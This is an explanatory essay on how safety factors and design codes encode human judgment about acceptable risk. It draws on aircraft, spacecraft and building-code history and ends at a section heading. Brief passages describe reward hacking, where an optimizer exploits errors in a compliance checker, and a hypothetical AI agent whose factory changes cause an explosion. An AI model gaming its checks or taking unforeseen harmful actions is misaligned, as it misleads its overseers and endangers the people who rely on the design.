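# Safety factors, design codes and acceptable-risk standards as encoded human judgment

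## How a judgment about risk becomes a number in a code

A design code is a published set of rules that a law or contract makes binding on a design. Codes exist for buildings, bridges, aircraft, boilers and many other things, and many of their rules are numbers, such as a minimum thickness, a maximum sway, or a ratio by which strength must exceed load. Each number rests partly on physics and partly on a judgment about how much danger is tolerable and how much it is reasonable to spend on reducing it. The people who made that judgment wrote it down in a form that other engineers could apply without repeating the argument.

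Builders have added spare strength since antiquity. Bakeer (2022), in *The theory of homogeneity of nonlinear structural systems*, traces the term "safety factor" to a work of 1729 by the engineer Forest de Belidor. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, says numerical factors probably came into use in the second half of the nineteenth century; in the 1860s the German railroad engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension. For most of the time since, the engineers who applied these numbers had some idea of what they were for. Computer programs now search for designs that meet a code at the lowest cost, and AI agents have begun to do the same. Whether such a search applies any of the judgment behind the numbers depends on what that judgment was and where it ended up.

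### One beam

Suppose a steel beam has to hold up a floor, and the engineer estimates that the load on it will never exceed 40 kilonewtons, about the weight of four metric tons. The code requires a safety factor of 1.5, so the beam must be able to carry 60 kilonewtons. The engineer picks one from the supplier's catalog that can carry 80. Its utilization, the share of its permitted capacity that the load uses, is 60/80, or 75%. For load L, strength R and required factor γ, the utilization is γL/R, and the beam complies if this is at most 1.

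A thinner beam that could carry exactly 60 would also comply, with a utilization of 100%, and would still have 50% more strength than the engineer expects it to need. It would lack the further reserve that the first beam has more or less by accident, because catalogs list beams in steps of size and the engineer had other beams to choose. No rule requires that reserve, and a program that minimizes steel will remove it.

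Terms vary between trades. In *White Paper on Factors of Safety*, a review for NASA, Raju, Stadler and colleagues (2012) distinguish the factor of safety, which is a requirement (here 1.5), from the margin of safety, which is what remains after the beam meets that requirement (80/60 − 1, or 0.33). They note that many textbooks use "factor of safety" for the ratio of actual strength to load, which is 2.0 for this beam. In building work, according to *Longevity of System Functions in Biology and Biomimetics*, which compares plants with buildings, engineers divide that ratio by the legally required factor to get a "reserve factor", which must be at least 1. The beam's reserve factor is 2.0/1.5, or 1.33, the reciprocal of its utilization.

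Modern building codes usually split the safety factor in two. In the form given in *Reliability Requirements*, the engineer divides a characteristic (deliberately cautious) strength by one factor, multiplies a characteristic load effect by another, and checks that the reduced strength is at least as large as the increased load effect. With factors of 1.2 on strength and 1.25 on load, which multiply to 1.5, the beam again comes out at 75%. The split lets code writers put more margin where they know less, for example on wind rather than on the weight of concrete. They choose the factors so that a beam exactly at the limit has the reliability they want, often stated as a reliability index, which is a distance between average strength and average load measured in standard deviations.

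### Why anyone writes the number down

No amount of steel makes a beam certain to hold. A heavier beam costs more, and that money could have improved safety elsewhere, so somebody has to decide how much strength is enough. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* describes a similar trade-off in trees. A thick stem can survive a storm even after insects have damaged it, but the tree may lose light to taller neighbors with less reserve strength.

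Each engineer could strike that balance alone for each project. The reasons for settling it in advance are partly practical but mostly social. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* compares engineering factors to the three-second rule for following another car, which saves drivers from calculating stopping distances. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff set out the social reasons in *Acceptable Risk* (1994), a proposal about hazardous technologies. A fixed level of risk gives designers a clear target and gives the public a short statement they can use to judge how well the authorities are protecting them. Regulators can settle disputes about values once, when they set the standard, and their technical staff can then "monitor compliance mechanically", which is much what writers of code-checking software hope for.

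Fairness also influences the number. A landlord who would accept a cheaper beam does not get to choose its safety factor, because the tenants underneath would bear the risk. Some regulations cap the risk to any one person, for instance at one chance in a million of death from a given emission for someone who lives at a plant's boundary for 70 years. Fischhoff reads such caps as a concern for individuals who would be overlooked if regulators considered only total costs and benefits.

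How a number gets chosen can be less orderly than its later justification. In 1954 Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed setting the acceptable daily intake of a food additive at one hundredth of the highest dose that caused no harm in animals. Regulators still use this factor of 100. Hansson reports that people now often explain it as a factor of 10 for the difference between animals and humans, times another 10 for differences among humans. The explanation seems to have come after the number, so nobody can recover the original judgment from it, though the number may still be a good one.

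In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to derive the right level of safety from evidence, a problem often phrased as "how safe is safe enough?" *Social benefit versus technological risk* proposed that society had already reached acceptable balances of benefit against accidental death through trial, error and correction, so the historical record could be used to measure what people accept. Code writers who use past buildings as their benchmark reason in much the same way. An advantage of this approach is that it relies on what people did rather than what they say. However, people may put up with a risk because they had no choice or because nobody told them about it. Starr partly acknowledged this, noting that the influence of authorities or dogma can distort what the public accepts in involuntary activities.

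Fischhoff goes further, objecting that people accept courses of action with risks attached, not risks in isolation. The same driver may overtake a slow car to save time but delay a trip home until well after the bars have closed to avoid drunk drivers. If so, no single level of risk can be acceptable everywhere. The US Environmental Protection Agency reached that conclusion when it surveyed a range of hazards to prepare for a case about vinyl chloride. A fixed cap at the plant boundary applies equally to a middle-aged worker who chose a cheap house near the gate and a child whose parents could not afford to move away. Fischhoff would call a technology acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. This test is very demanding, and Fischhoff concedes that nobody can interview everyone about everything. Even if the test is impractical, the objection still applies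 to the many fixed levels in codes.

### What code writers settle besides the margin

Code writers have to decide which hazards a code covers. Engineers accept responsibility for whether a bridge stands up. But people also climb its arches, throw things from it at passing boats and jump off it. Hansson points out that bridge designers have not traditionally treated most of this as their responsibility. A design can satisfy every rule about structural strength and still have a railing that is far too low.

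Engineers must also decide how to model the hazards that count, including whether to treat a load as steady or moving, what to assume about the beam's supports, and how far to trust a two-dimensional analysis of a three-dimensional structure. Raju and colleagues list a dozen or more considerations of this kind and say that the safety factor rests on "engineering judgment and experience". NASA usually uses a factor of 1.4 for metal structures, while the factor for airframes is 1.5.

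NASA's safety factor of 1.4 is also meant only for systems with well-characterized materials, well-understood load paths and manufacture to aerospace standards. A casting of unknown quality doesn't meet these conditions, so there is no basis for assuming that 1.4 is adequate for it.

A safety factor holds only if people check that the hardware meets it. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA had to deal with a problem in the rings that attached the solid rocket boosters to the external tank. Tests on a scrapped ring had shown that its steel was weaker than the design required, and the accident board told NASA to reinstate the factor of 1.4 for the rings. NASA then audited four projects and found that the vast majority of the hardware met the standard. Where managers had waived or relaxed it, they had given technical reasons, which the auditors judged necessary but not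 sufficient. The auditors recommended that no waiver should serve as a precedent for the next flight.

Codes also differ in how much they leave to the designer. A prescriptive rule specifies the solution, such as covering a column with 25 millimeters of fireproof board, while a performance rule specifies the result, such as a column that resists fire adequately. Anyone with a ruler can check the prescriptive rule, but it gives no guidance on materials its writers had never seen. The performance rule allows new materials, but a competent person must decide what "adequately" means for each building. Such decisions are usually called engineering discretion, and codes leave room for them both explicitly and by omission. A safety factor falls somewhere between the two kinds of rule, since it fixes the margin but leaves shape, material and layout open. A program can test for 25 millimeters, but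 it can test for "adequately" only after someone replaces the word with something measurable, perhaps 60 minutes in a furnace, which then becomes the rule.

### What the margin is for

Engineers do not agree on what the extra half in a safety factor of 1.5 is for. According to the standard accounts that Hansson summarizes, it compensates for higher loads than anyone foresaw, worse materials, imperfect theory, possibly unknown ways of failing, and human error. With enough data, one could describe the variation in loads and materials by probabilities, but data tend to be scarce for the extreme values that cause failures. Engineers often cannot tell from test results which of two distributions describes a material's strength, and the two may agree closely in the middle but differ greatly in the tails, where the failures are. The other three are errors in the theory or in its use, and it is hard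 to see how a calculation could allow for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

Hansson gives the example of a shipbuilder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The analysis puts the cost of lifeboats at more than a billion dollars per life saved, money that would save far more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer keeps the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis might be wrong. He later compared probabilistic assessment with safety factors in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011). The paper concludes that probabilistic assessment is good for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, but that safety factors remain indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

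The rival view is that safety factors are a stopgap. Hansson quotes a 1993 paper on aircraft composites that calls reliability-based design "much more reasonable" in theory and attributes the continued use of factors to a lack of statistics. *Reliability based structural design* holds that a Bayesian analysis, which can assign probabilities to an engineer's own ignorance, should in principle account for all the uncertainties, but notes that engineers in practice still also rely on other safety concepts, such as robustness. That reliance may be justified. A Bayesian can assign a probability to the model having missed something, but it is not clear what evidence would make one such number better than another.

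A more awkward challenge comes from supporters of safety factors. Raju and colleagues deny that NASA's factor exists to cover uncertain external loads, major variation in materials, or a poor understanding of how a part may fail, which contradicts much of Hansson's list. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) takes a similar line, arguing that a factor of 1.5 on load assumes that the analyst has listed the failures that matter and that any missing ones resemble those listed. Fauriat says a language model wrote the prose to an argument that Fauriat developed and stands by.

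Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between what engineers intend a factor to do and what it does. If unexpected corrosion removes a fifth of the strength of the beam that just complied, its strength drops from 60 to 48 and it still carries its load of 40. An extra half may do very little against a fire, or against a vibration that builds up with every footstep. So the margin protects against unknown dangers only if they act like a bit more load or a bit less strength. It can likewise absorb a mistake of 20%, but not a misplaced decimal point. Thorburn and MacArthur, who wrote as the European structural codes were coming in, thought that too much attention to the factors "disguises the real risk of failure", which lay in gross errors of design or construction. The reserve beyond the code's requirement protects in the same way as the required part, so the catalog beam could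 lose half its strength before the floor came down, while the thinner one could lose only a third.

### Three places where judgment can be lost

A code's requirements don't fully reflect the safety a society wants, partly because the code leaves out some hazards and partly because it generalizes. *Reliability Requirements* explains that code writers fit safety factors to whole classes of design, using general assumptions about consequences and uncertainty. An ordinary office beam gets roughly the reliability they intended, but an unusual beam with an unmeasured load and a crowd underneath may well get the same factor of 1.5.

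More is lost when a code is turned into a checker, software that tests a design against whatever parts of the code someone has made computable. *Physics-in-the-Loop* (2026) gives a small example, an AI design system that starts from a load case (where the supports are, what forces act on the part, and what space it must fit in). The system produces a computer model of an aluminum part, and a solver calculates the stresses. The objective is a safety factor between 2.0 and 5.0 with as little volume as possible. That range comes from a textbook and is consistent with engineering practice, but Hansson notes that engineers may need one factor against permanent deformation and another against fatigue, the slow damage caused by repeated loading. A target range for one load case keeps the number but omits the question of which failures need one. Because the objective rewards low volume, the parts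 would also probably end up with safety factors close to 2.0.

The checker can also do the arithmetic correctly and still misstate the safety margin. In a simple beam, stress rises in proportion to load, so multiplying either one by 1.5 gives the same result. If a compressive force also acts along the beam's length, the stress grows faster than the load. Bakeer writes this as E(γF) = γⁿE(F), where E is the effect of a load F, γ is the factor applied to the load, and n measures how steeply the effect rises. If n = 2, a beam with strength for 1.5 times the calculated stress reaches its limit when the load has risen by only 22%, because 1.22 squared is about 1.5. A checker that multiplies the calculated stress by 1.5 would still report a margin of 1.5. The European code's simplified rule for such cases is to apply the factor to the load when the effect grows faster than the load, and to the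 effect otherwise. Bakeer argues that this rule stops working once several loads act together.

The last gap is between the checker's model and the real structure. Structural engineers get little feedback. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* observes that they rarely know the actual stresses in a structure, rarely monitor how far it bends and, because most structures never collapse, generally don't know how much strength was in reserve. Engineers who work on pipes and spillways can at least watch them perform. Some of the unknown reserve exists because code models are simple and err on the cautious side. TUM's *Structural design code of the 21th century*, a research project in Munich, calls this "hidden safety" and aims to reveal it, so that code writers can deliberately give some of it up to save material. That is reasonable if someone then makes that decision. A program that combines a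 more accurate solver with the old factors will remove the hidden safety without anyone having decided to.

One model's output can also become another's input. Fauriat describes how a thermal specialist hands a temperature to a structural specialist, who treats it as a fact rather than a conditional prediction, until the final result has eight significant digits and no record of the doubts along the way. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), a paper on the safety of very capable AI agents, Koen Holtman imagines one that runs a car factory, alters the equipment to speed up production, and fails to predict a slow runaway process that blows up the factory twenty minutes later. Simulation could help estimate that risk, but Holtman expects a gap between simulation and reality to remain, as it does when bridge engineers simulate oscillations. Bridge engineers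 deal with that gap through a safety culture, which Holtman says includes unwritten rules, whereas a checker contains only some of the written ones.

### Why a search presses harder than a person

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. AI researchers use the term "reward hacking" when a system scores well on its stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose, even if nothing intended to cheat. Fauriat groups both with distribution shift, the failure of a model on data unlike its training data, and sums up: "The frame was fixed, and the world moved." That describes distribution shift well enough, but reward hacking can happen in an unchanged world, because the design changes to exploit errors in the measure.

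Suppose a program generates 1,000 candidate beams of equal weight and true strength, and the checker's strength estimates are right on average but carry independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10%. An engineer who tries one candidate gets, on average, a fair estimate. The program keeps the candidate with the highest estimate, which on average lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the beam looks about 32% stronger than it is. If the program then trims that beam until the checker reports a utilization of exactly 100% with a safety factor of 1.5, the true ratio of strength to load is 1.5/1.32, or about 1.14. With the same checker and safety factor but only ten candidates, the ratio would be about 1.3.

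The errors of real checkers are not independent, because similar designs share them, and to that extent the figures are too pessimistic. But some errors are systematic. If the checker has no test for fatigue, a search for the lightest part will consistently tend toward parts that save material by sacrificing fatigue resistance. If the code itself omits a hazard, the search will also leave out any protection against it that costs something. An engineer with a week to finish the job does not explore that far, but rounds up, reuses a detail that worked on the last building, and stops at 75%.

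Slow work was also useful because it created what Fauriat calls friction. Someone who spends weeks building an analysis by hand has to enter each assumption, and a colleague can ask about it. Automation removes most of this friction, and Fauriat fears that institutions will spend money on producing designs just when people who can judge them are scarce. But a program that can try a thousand beams can also test each beam against a thousand loads, far more than any engineer would have had time for. This more thorough checking leaves less room for error in translating the code into software, although the program will still test only for hazards that somebody thought to include.

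## The factor of 1.5 in aircraft structures

An airliner's structure must carry one and a half times the greatest load its designers expect in service. This factor of 1.5 is older than the jet airliner. Engineers who worked on the rules in the 1930s later described where it came from, and their account differs from the one many engineers have since learned on the job.

### Limit load and ultimate load

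Aircraft engineers call the greatest load expected in service the "limit load". Multiplying it by the safety factor gives the "ultimate load". The structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent deformation and the ultimate load without breaking, though the ultimate load may leave it bent.

Engineers usually state flight loads in multiples of g. At 2.5 g the wings must lift 2.5 times the aircraft's weight. According to Sieker (2012), in the system-safety mailing-list exchange *QF 32 and the Airbus A380*, European rules require airliners with their flaps retracted to withstand 2.5 g upward and 1 g downward. These are limit loads, so the upward ultimate load is 1.5 × 2.5, or 3.75 g.

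If a wing fitting carries 100 kilonewtons at 2.5 g, it must be able to withstand 150 kilonewtons. If its allowable load is 165 kilonewtons, its margin of safety is 165/(1.5 × 100) − 1, or 0.10. A margin of zero corresponds to a utilization of 100%. A fitting with a margin of −0.03 does not comply, although it could still carry about 45% more than limit load.

This arithmetic assumes that the load in every part rises in proportion to g. Muller and Schmid (1978) point out in *Factor of Safety*, a history written for the US Air Force, that aerodynamic effects make this assumption inaccurate, so some parts reach 150% of their limit load before others do.

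### From a factor of 2 to 1.5

In September 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to his father that he was building his machine to hold about five times his weight. By the 1920s the US Army specified a "load factor" for each type of aircraft, the number of g the structure had to reach before it failed. Engineers assumed this was about twice the g that pilots would use. Muller and Schmid describe the assumed factor of 2 as more an opinion than a finding, since few people had measured what pilots did.

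Measurements soon undermined it. In 1924 James Doolittle reached 7.8 g in a sharp pull-up, in a fighter with a design load factor of 8.5. The Army raised the design load factor for fighters to 12, but by 1930 a PW-9 fighter had reached 9 g, so the ratio of design load to measured load was only 1.33. Aircraft were regularly reaching two-thirds or more of their design load without damage.

In the PW-9 tests, the loads on the tail came to about two-thirds of the design loads. Two reports interpreted this result differently because they assumed different safety factors. One took 2 as the proper factor and concluded that the design loads were too low. The other took 1.5 and found some support for the existing requirements. Neither had the statistics to show which factor was right, and Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, say that nobody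 could substantiate 1.5 statistically at the time.

The Army adopted 1.5 for tail loads in 1930 and for aircraft structures generally in March 1934. Civil rules followed that year. The factor came with a diagram showing the combinations of speed and acceleration at which a pilot could fly without permanently bending the aircraft. Drawing its upper edge high enough to cover the highest accelerations on record would have meant designing fighters to 15.75 g, and the engineers judged that this was not worth the extra weight and lost performance. They kept the load factors already in use and accepted that a pilot might sometimes exceed the limit.

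So the new factor did not make aircraft weaker. A fighter built to 12 g was as strong as before, but its official limit was now 8 g rather than the 6 g that a factor of 2 would have given. The factor matched how people were already flying aircraft without breaking them. F. R. Shanley, who worked on the civil rules, favored 1.5 partly because it allowed the higher limit, and noted that it imposed no penalty on existing aircraft.

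Germany settled on a factor of 1.8 in 1936, while Britain kept 2.0 until that year and only later came down to 1.5. The higher factors did not necessarily produce stronger aircraft, because the required strength also depended on the limit load being multiplied. *The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements* (Ebner, 1957) compared the rules for very heavy aircraft. The American rules multiplied a limit of 2.5 g by 1.5 to get 3.75 g, and the German rules multiplied a limit of 2.0 g by 1.8 to get 3.6 g, so the American aircraft had to be 4% stronger despite the lower factor. Ebner thought both the factors and the limits were empirical quantities with hardly any physical significance.

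### The aluminum explanation

A popular explanation is that the factor of 1.5 comes from a property of aluminum. A metal has a yield strength, at which it starts to deform permanently, and a higher ultimate strength, at which it breaks. If the ultimate strength is 1.5 times the yield strength, a part that only just avoids permanent deformation at limit load will also only just survive ultimate load. Raju and colleagues give this as the origin of the factor, saying that 17ST, the common aircraft alloy of 1932, had a ratio of 1.5.

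The published strengths do not support this. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen's *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* reproduces a table from a 1940 handbook in which 17ST sheet yields at 32,000 pounds per square inch and breaks at 55,000, a ratio of 1.72. A newer alloy, 24ST, came closer to 1.5, at 1.55, but it was only then coming into use, and the Army had already applied 1.5 to tails. A. Epstein, who wrote the Army's 1936 structural specification, said that the new alloy supported the decision but did not cause it. He called the factor "an opinion of what was representative of service flight operations".

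Zipay and colleagues go too far when they say that the other airframe materials of the time did not have a ratio of 1.5. Their table gives 1.53 for a common steel and 1.52 for spruce in bending, so anyone looking for a material with a ratio of about 1.5 could have found one. The dates and the recollections of Epstein and Shanley are better evidence than the table.

The mistaken explanation nearly led to a change in 1939, when the head of the Army's structures branch seriously considered lowering the factor because yield strength was closer to ultimate strength in newer alloys. His reasoning would have been sound if the factor had come from the alloy, but he took no action after hearing that it was tied to the many uncertainties of aircraft design.

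### What the extra half covers

The explanation he heard in 1939 mentioned fatigue, inaccurate stress analysis, variations in the thickness of parts and, possibly, shellfire. Ebner lists inaccuracies in loads, stresses, materials and dimensions. Zipay and colleagues think the factor covers far less: loads above the limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. They say it does not cover mistakes in the analysis, poor design, variation in materials, or manufacturing errors such as misdrilled holes.

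Raju and colleagues exclude uncertain external loads from what the factor covers but include the accuracy of the analysis. Some of this conflict may be a matter of wording, because predicting gusts inaccurately is different from flying into an unusually severe gust, but the disagreement about analysis is harder to explain that way.

The narrow view makes practical sense because if every department assumes that the factor covers its own errors, they will all rely on the same 50% margin. Suppose a part is 5% too thin, its metal is 5% too weak, and the analysis overstates its strength enough to reduce the factor by another 10%. The real factor is then 1.5 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 1.22, before the aircraft has flown through any bad weather.

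Aircraft do exceed their limit loads, though rarely. Zipay and colleagues list seven airliners that broke up or crashed after doing so between 1963 and 1991, six of them in storms or severe turbulence. Others survived. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, and the people on board felt as much as 5 g before the captain recovered control. That is well above 3.75 g, so the aircraft may have been stronger than the rules required, but the comparison is rough because the load on a wing also depends on the aircraft's weight at the time.

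### Why spacecraft use 1.4

The figure of 1.4 comes from the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a US Air Force spaceplane project. Engineers designing its booster wanted to save weight by loading the metal closer to its yield strength. They lowered the ultimate factor to 1.4 but added a factor of 1.1 against yielding, because they were unsure how large pressure vessels would behave under flight loads and heat. They intended the two factors to be used together, and only for that booster.

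NASA nevertheless came to accept 1.4 with a yield factor of 1.0. Zipay and colleagues say that the agency compensated with other safeguards, such as updating the steering software on launch day to reduce loads, restricting maneuvers during re-entry, and checking structural models against flight measurements. In the 1990s a working group from all the NASA centers confirmed 1.4 for both crewed and robotic spacecraft, reasoning that a lower factor would save too little weight to justify the added risk. These reasons are reasonable, but they are not the original ones, and a reader cannot infer either set from the number alone.

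The use of the 2.0 factor for untested structures departed even further from its original purpose. Early in the shuttle program, engineers agreed that a calculated factor of 2.0 could justify modifications to certain Air Force payloads, which had already passed tests to ultimate load. Designers of other payloads then treated 2.0 as general permission to skip testing. NASA's Constellation program eventually had to state in its requirements that no such "analysis-only" factor exists.

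Raju and colleagues describe a more elaborate rule for the shuttle's external tank. It allowed a factor of 1.25 for steady, highly predictable loads and 1.4 for the rest, weighted by their shares of the total load. A part with 75% steady loads needed a factor of about 1.29, but a part below 75% needed the full 1.4. The distinction is sensible, but because the required factor jumps at 75%, a program minimizing weight would benefit considerably from moving a part just over that threshold, even if nobody understood its loads any better.

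### Weight, and what a zero margin relies on

Extra structural weight adds weight elsewhere, because a heavier aircraft needs more fuel and bigger engines. Muller and Schmid describe a fighter design in which raising the factor from 1.5 to 1.875 added 338 pounds of structure and 591 pounds to the aircraft as a whole. Removing weight late is also expensive, at about $50,000 a pound on the shuttle. Designers therefore have strong reasons to reduce every margin toward zero.

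Lowering the factor would save less weight than managers tend to hope. Based on a study of aluminum aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, Zipay and colleagues assume that structural weight varies as the factor raised to the power 0.604, so lowering it from 1.5 to 1.4 would save about 4%. They recommend saving weight in other ways, such as tighter manufacturing tolerances, hand-selected metal, optimization software and the removal of arbitrary "uncertainty factors". These changes would keep the nominal factor at 1.5 but remove hidden safety margins, and the evidence that 1.5 was enough came from aircraft that had those margins.

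In 1978, Muller and Schmid cited a study of multi-span structures in which simplified analysis had led engineers to use up to 70% more steel than rigorous analysis would have required. The study closed with the question of whether such structures would still be safe enough once computers made rigorous analysis easy. Muller and Schmid thought the question applied equally to aircraft and the factor of 1.5.

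An aircraft with almost no margin depends on other people doing their work properly. Test crews measure loads in flight to check that the limit load is realistic. Materials engineers set allowable strengths statistically, often at a value that 99% of the metal should exceed. Inspectors check that the factory built what the drawings show.

Fatigue must be treated separately because a static factor does not limit the damage from repeated loads. Ebner reports tests in which stronger aluminum alloys lasted no longer than weaker ones under repeated loading. To reach a life of ten million miles, parts in one high-strength alloy would have needed a static factor of about 2.3. The early solution was to retire an aircraft before it had weakened too much, but TU Delft's *Safety Philosophies* (2018), a course text, notes that operators often want to keep flying longer. US Air Force designers now assume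 that cracks exist and plan for them. EASA's *AD 2012-0089R1* (2012), an order from the European aviation safety agency, required operators to look for cracks in part of the Airbus A380's front wing spar before 3,074 flight cycles, and then at least every 1,250. Manufacturers also wear out a complete aircraft on the ground. Boeing's *Bending the 777-9* (2026) describes a rig that averages about 160 cycles a day, used after engineers tested thousands of small material samples and then larger assemblies.

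The Air Force once normally limited new aircraft to 80% of certain design loads in flight until an identical airframe had passed its ultimate-load test on the ground. For prototypes that would never get that test, designers could avoid this limit by using a safety factor of 1.875 (1.5/0.8) and testing the aircraft on the ground to 110% of limit load. Under this rule, the factor of 1.5 was for designs tested to ultimate load, and it had to be 25% higher without that test.

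### Three tests to the edge

On January 14, 1995, Boeing bent the wings of a 777 upward until they broke. According to Aviation Week, the wings had moved about 25 feet by then. Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995* puts the failure at 154% of the maximum expected load. The wings exceeded the required 150% by less than 3%, which is about as efficient as a compliant structure can be.

The Airbus A380 fell just short of the 1.5 factor in its wing test. In February 2006 both wings of a test airframe cracked between the engines as the load rose from 1.45 to 1.5 times the limit, a range given in ATW's *Other News* (2006). AINonline's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) puts the shortfall at about 3% and suggests that earlier efforts to save weight may have left no margin for error. The computer model had predicted the failure point to within 3%, which is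 impressive accuracy, but a design with no margin will fail the test if its predicted strength is 3% too high.

Airbus did not repeat the test. According to Flight International, Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's parent company, told reporters that the company had enough evidence to prove the wing was good. Airbus designed strips to stiffen the members that run along the wing, and submitted the change to the European regulator. The change added 30 kilograms to wings already built, including 14 kilograms of bolts, according to a trade report copied into the forum thread *A380 modification because of the test results*. The A380 then received its certificate without a second destructive test, according to another message in *QF 32 and the Airbus A380*.

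Boeing's 777X had a similar failure in a September 2019 test. The underside of the fuselage buckled and tore open at 1.48 times limit load, according to The Columbian's *Boeing 777X's fuselage tears open in test*. By then the wings had bent up by more than 28 feet. The test simulated 3.75 g, compared with a maximum of about 1.3 g in normal flight. The newspaper expected regulators to accept a local reinforcement backed by analysis, again with no retest.

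A fixed requirement can bend in this way because the basis of certification is "analysis supported by test", as an executive on Boeing's 787 program told Hoversten in *Then & Now Under Stress*. The calculations cover thousands of parts and many load cases, and the big test checks whether they are reliable. A wing that breaks close to its predicted strength is good evidence for the model, and engineers can use the corrected model to size a repair. But nobody has loaded the repaired wing to 150%, and the next weakest part may be somewhere the test never reached. Models can also be wrong at lower loads. In May 2009 the 787's composite wings did not behave as the model predicted in what Sampson (2026), in *The debrief*, calls a supposedly routine test at limit load.

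Accepting the A380 repair was probably reasonable, because the shortfall was small and the weak spot had been identified. A pass/fail check would have ruled it out, because the structure reached a factor of 1.45, below the required 1.5.

### One factor, uneven reliability

Critics have long objected that the same factor of 1.5 provides different amounts of safety on different aircraft. *Factors of Safety*, the collection for NATO's aeronautical research group that included Muller and Schmid's paper, criticized inconsistencies and the lack of a rational basis. Zipay and colleagues show how large the differences could be with a simple model, which assumes that loads follow a normal distribution and that the structure breaks exactly at ultimate load. If the limit load is three standard deviations above the mean, the ultimate load is 4.5 above it, and about three load events in a million will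 exceed the ultimate load. If the limit load is only two standard deviations above the mean, the ultimate load is three above it, and about 1,350 load events in a million will exceed it, some 400 times as many.

The factor also applies equally to the known and uncertain parts of a load. In level flight a wing carries 1 g, which engineers know precisely, but they don't know precisely how much a gust will add. Suppose it adds 1.5 g. Multiplying the total by 1.5 gives 3.75 g, while multiplying only the gust gives 3.25 g. For an equal downward gust, the results are −0.75 g and −1.25 g. Multiplying the total therefore requires more strength than necessary for upward gusts and too little for downward ones. Ebner raised this problem in 1957.

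Calculating a probability of failure for each design would in principle remove the unevenness, and writers of building codes later partly adopted this approach. Muller and Schmid doubted it would work as well for aircraft, partly because designers lacked the necessary statistics. They also thought the successful history of the 1.5 factor could not be lightly dismissed, even though nobody could say how much safety it provided.

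The record strongly supports keeping 1.5 together with the practices around it. It is much weaker evidence for the number alone, because the factor's effect can't be separated from the effects of cautious load estimates, testing, inspection and the uncounted strength of older designs. A designer who removes one of these can't cite the record as proof that the rest are enough.

Regulators have mostly kept the factor and added qualifications to it. The 1934 civil rule set a minimum of 1.5 "unless otherwise specified", and the modern US rule for airliners opens with the same words. Separate factors apply to castings, fittings and pressurized cabins. European rules also make an exception for aircraft whose control systems affect the loads on the structure. If such a system fails in flight, the factor on the resulting loads can fall from 1.5 to as little as 1.25, depending on how unlikely the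 failure is.

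## Building codes calibrated to past practice

Building codes rely on probability much more than aircraft regulations do. In the United States the change goes back to *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion* (National Bureau of Standards, 1980), by the structural engineers Bruce Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell. They wanted one set of load factors that would work for steel, concrete, timber, aluminum and masonry. They used probability theory to find the factors, but took the level of safety from the buildings that American engineers were already designing.

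### Why one factor was not enough

Engineers traditionally limited the stress under everyday loads to a fixed fraction of the material's strength, about two-thirds for many steel beams. This rule is easy to apply but gives uneven safety. The weight of a roof is much easier to predict than the weight of the snow on it, so a heavy concrete roof is less likely to fail than a light one that meets the same stress limit.

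The method can also be dangerous when one load counteracts another. Suppose the weight of a tower compresses its base with a stress of 400 pounds per square inch, and the wind pulls up on one side with 500. The net tension is 100. If the material can take a tension of 200, the safety factor appears to be 2. But a wind load only 20% higher pulls with 600, which raises the net tension to 200 and cracks the tower. The National Bureau of Standards report mentions this as the suspected cause of the cooling tower failures at Ferrybridge in England.

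Some codes already used separate factors for strength and for different loads. The American concrete code multiplied the permanent load by 1.4 and the load from people and furniture by 1.7, because the second varies more. But committees had chosen these values largely by intuition, and nobody knew how much safety they provided.

### Measuring the gap between strength and load

The four engineers began by collecting statistics on three ratios that determine the strength of a steel beam. On average, beams in laboratory tests carried 1.02 times what theory predicted, steel from the mill was 1.05 times as strong as specified, and the beams' dimensions matched the handbook. Multiplying these ratios shows that an average beam is about 1.07 times as strong as its nominal value. The ratios' coefficients of variation (the spread of each ratio as a share of its average) were 6%, 10% and 5%. The square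 root of the sum of their squares gives a coefficient of variation of about 13% for the beam's strength.

Loads vary more. The permanent load averaged 1.05 times the calculated value, with a coefficient of variation of 10%. The coefficient was 25% for the greatest load from people and furniture in 50 years, 37% for wind, and more than 100% for earthquakes. Some of these figures came from measurements and some from professional opinion. In *Load and Resistance Factor Design*, a 1981 paper for steel designers, Galambos called the values for beams "the best that a number of experienced people could come up with".

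The reliability index combines these statistics into one number. In its simplest form it is

β = ln(R/Q) / √(V_R² + V_Q²)

where R is the average strength, Q is the average load, and V_R and V_Q are their coefficients of variation. A member fails when its strength divided by its load drops below 1, which is when the logarithm of that ratio drops below zero. The top of the formula is roughly how far the average member is from that point, and the bottom is the combined uncertainty, so β counts how many standard deviations lie between them.

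Suppose the average strength is 1.9 times the average load, V_R is 0.13 and V_Q is 0.17. The logarithm of 1.9 is 0.642, the combined uncertainty is √(0.0169 + 0.0289), or 0.214, and β is 3.0. If the logarithm of the ratio of strength to load follows a normal distribution, the chance of failure is about 0.0013, or 1 in 740. If V_Q were 0.25, β would drop to about 2.3 and the chance of failure would rise to about 1 in 90. To bring β back to 3.0, the designer would need an average strength 2.33 times the average load.

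The study used a more elaborate version that accounts for the shapes of the distributions, and found that the simple one gave similar results. Even so, the study calls the resulting probability "notional", meaning that it is useful at best for comparing designs.

### What the existing designs had in common

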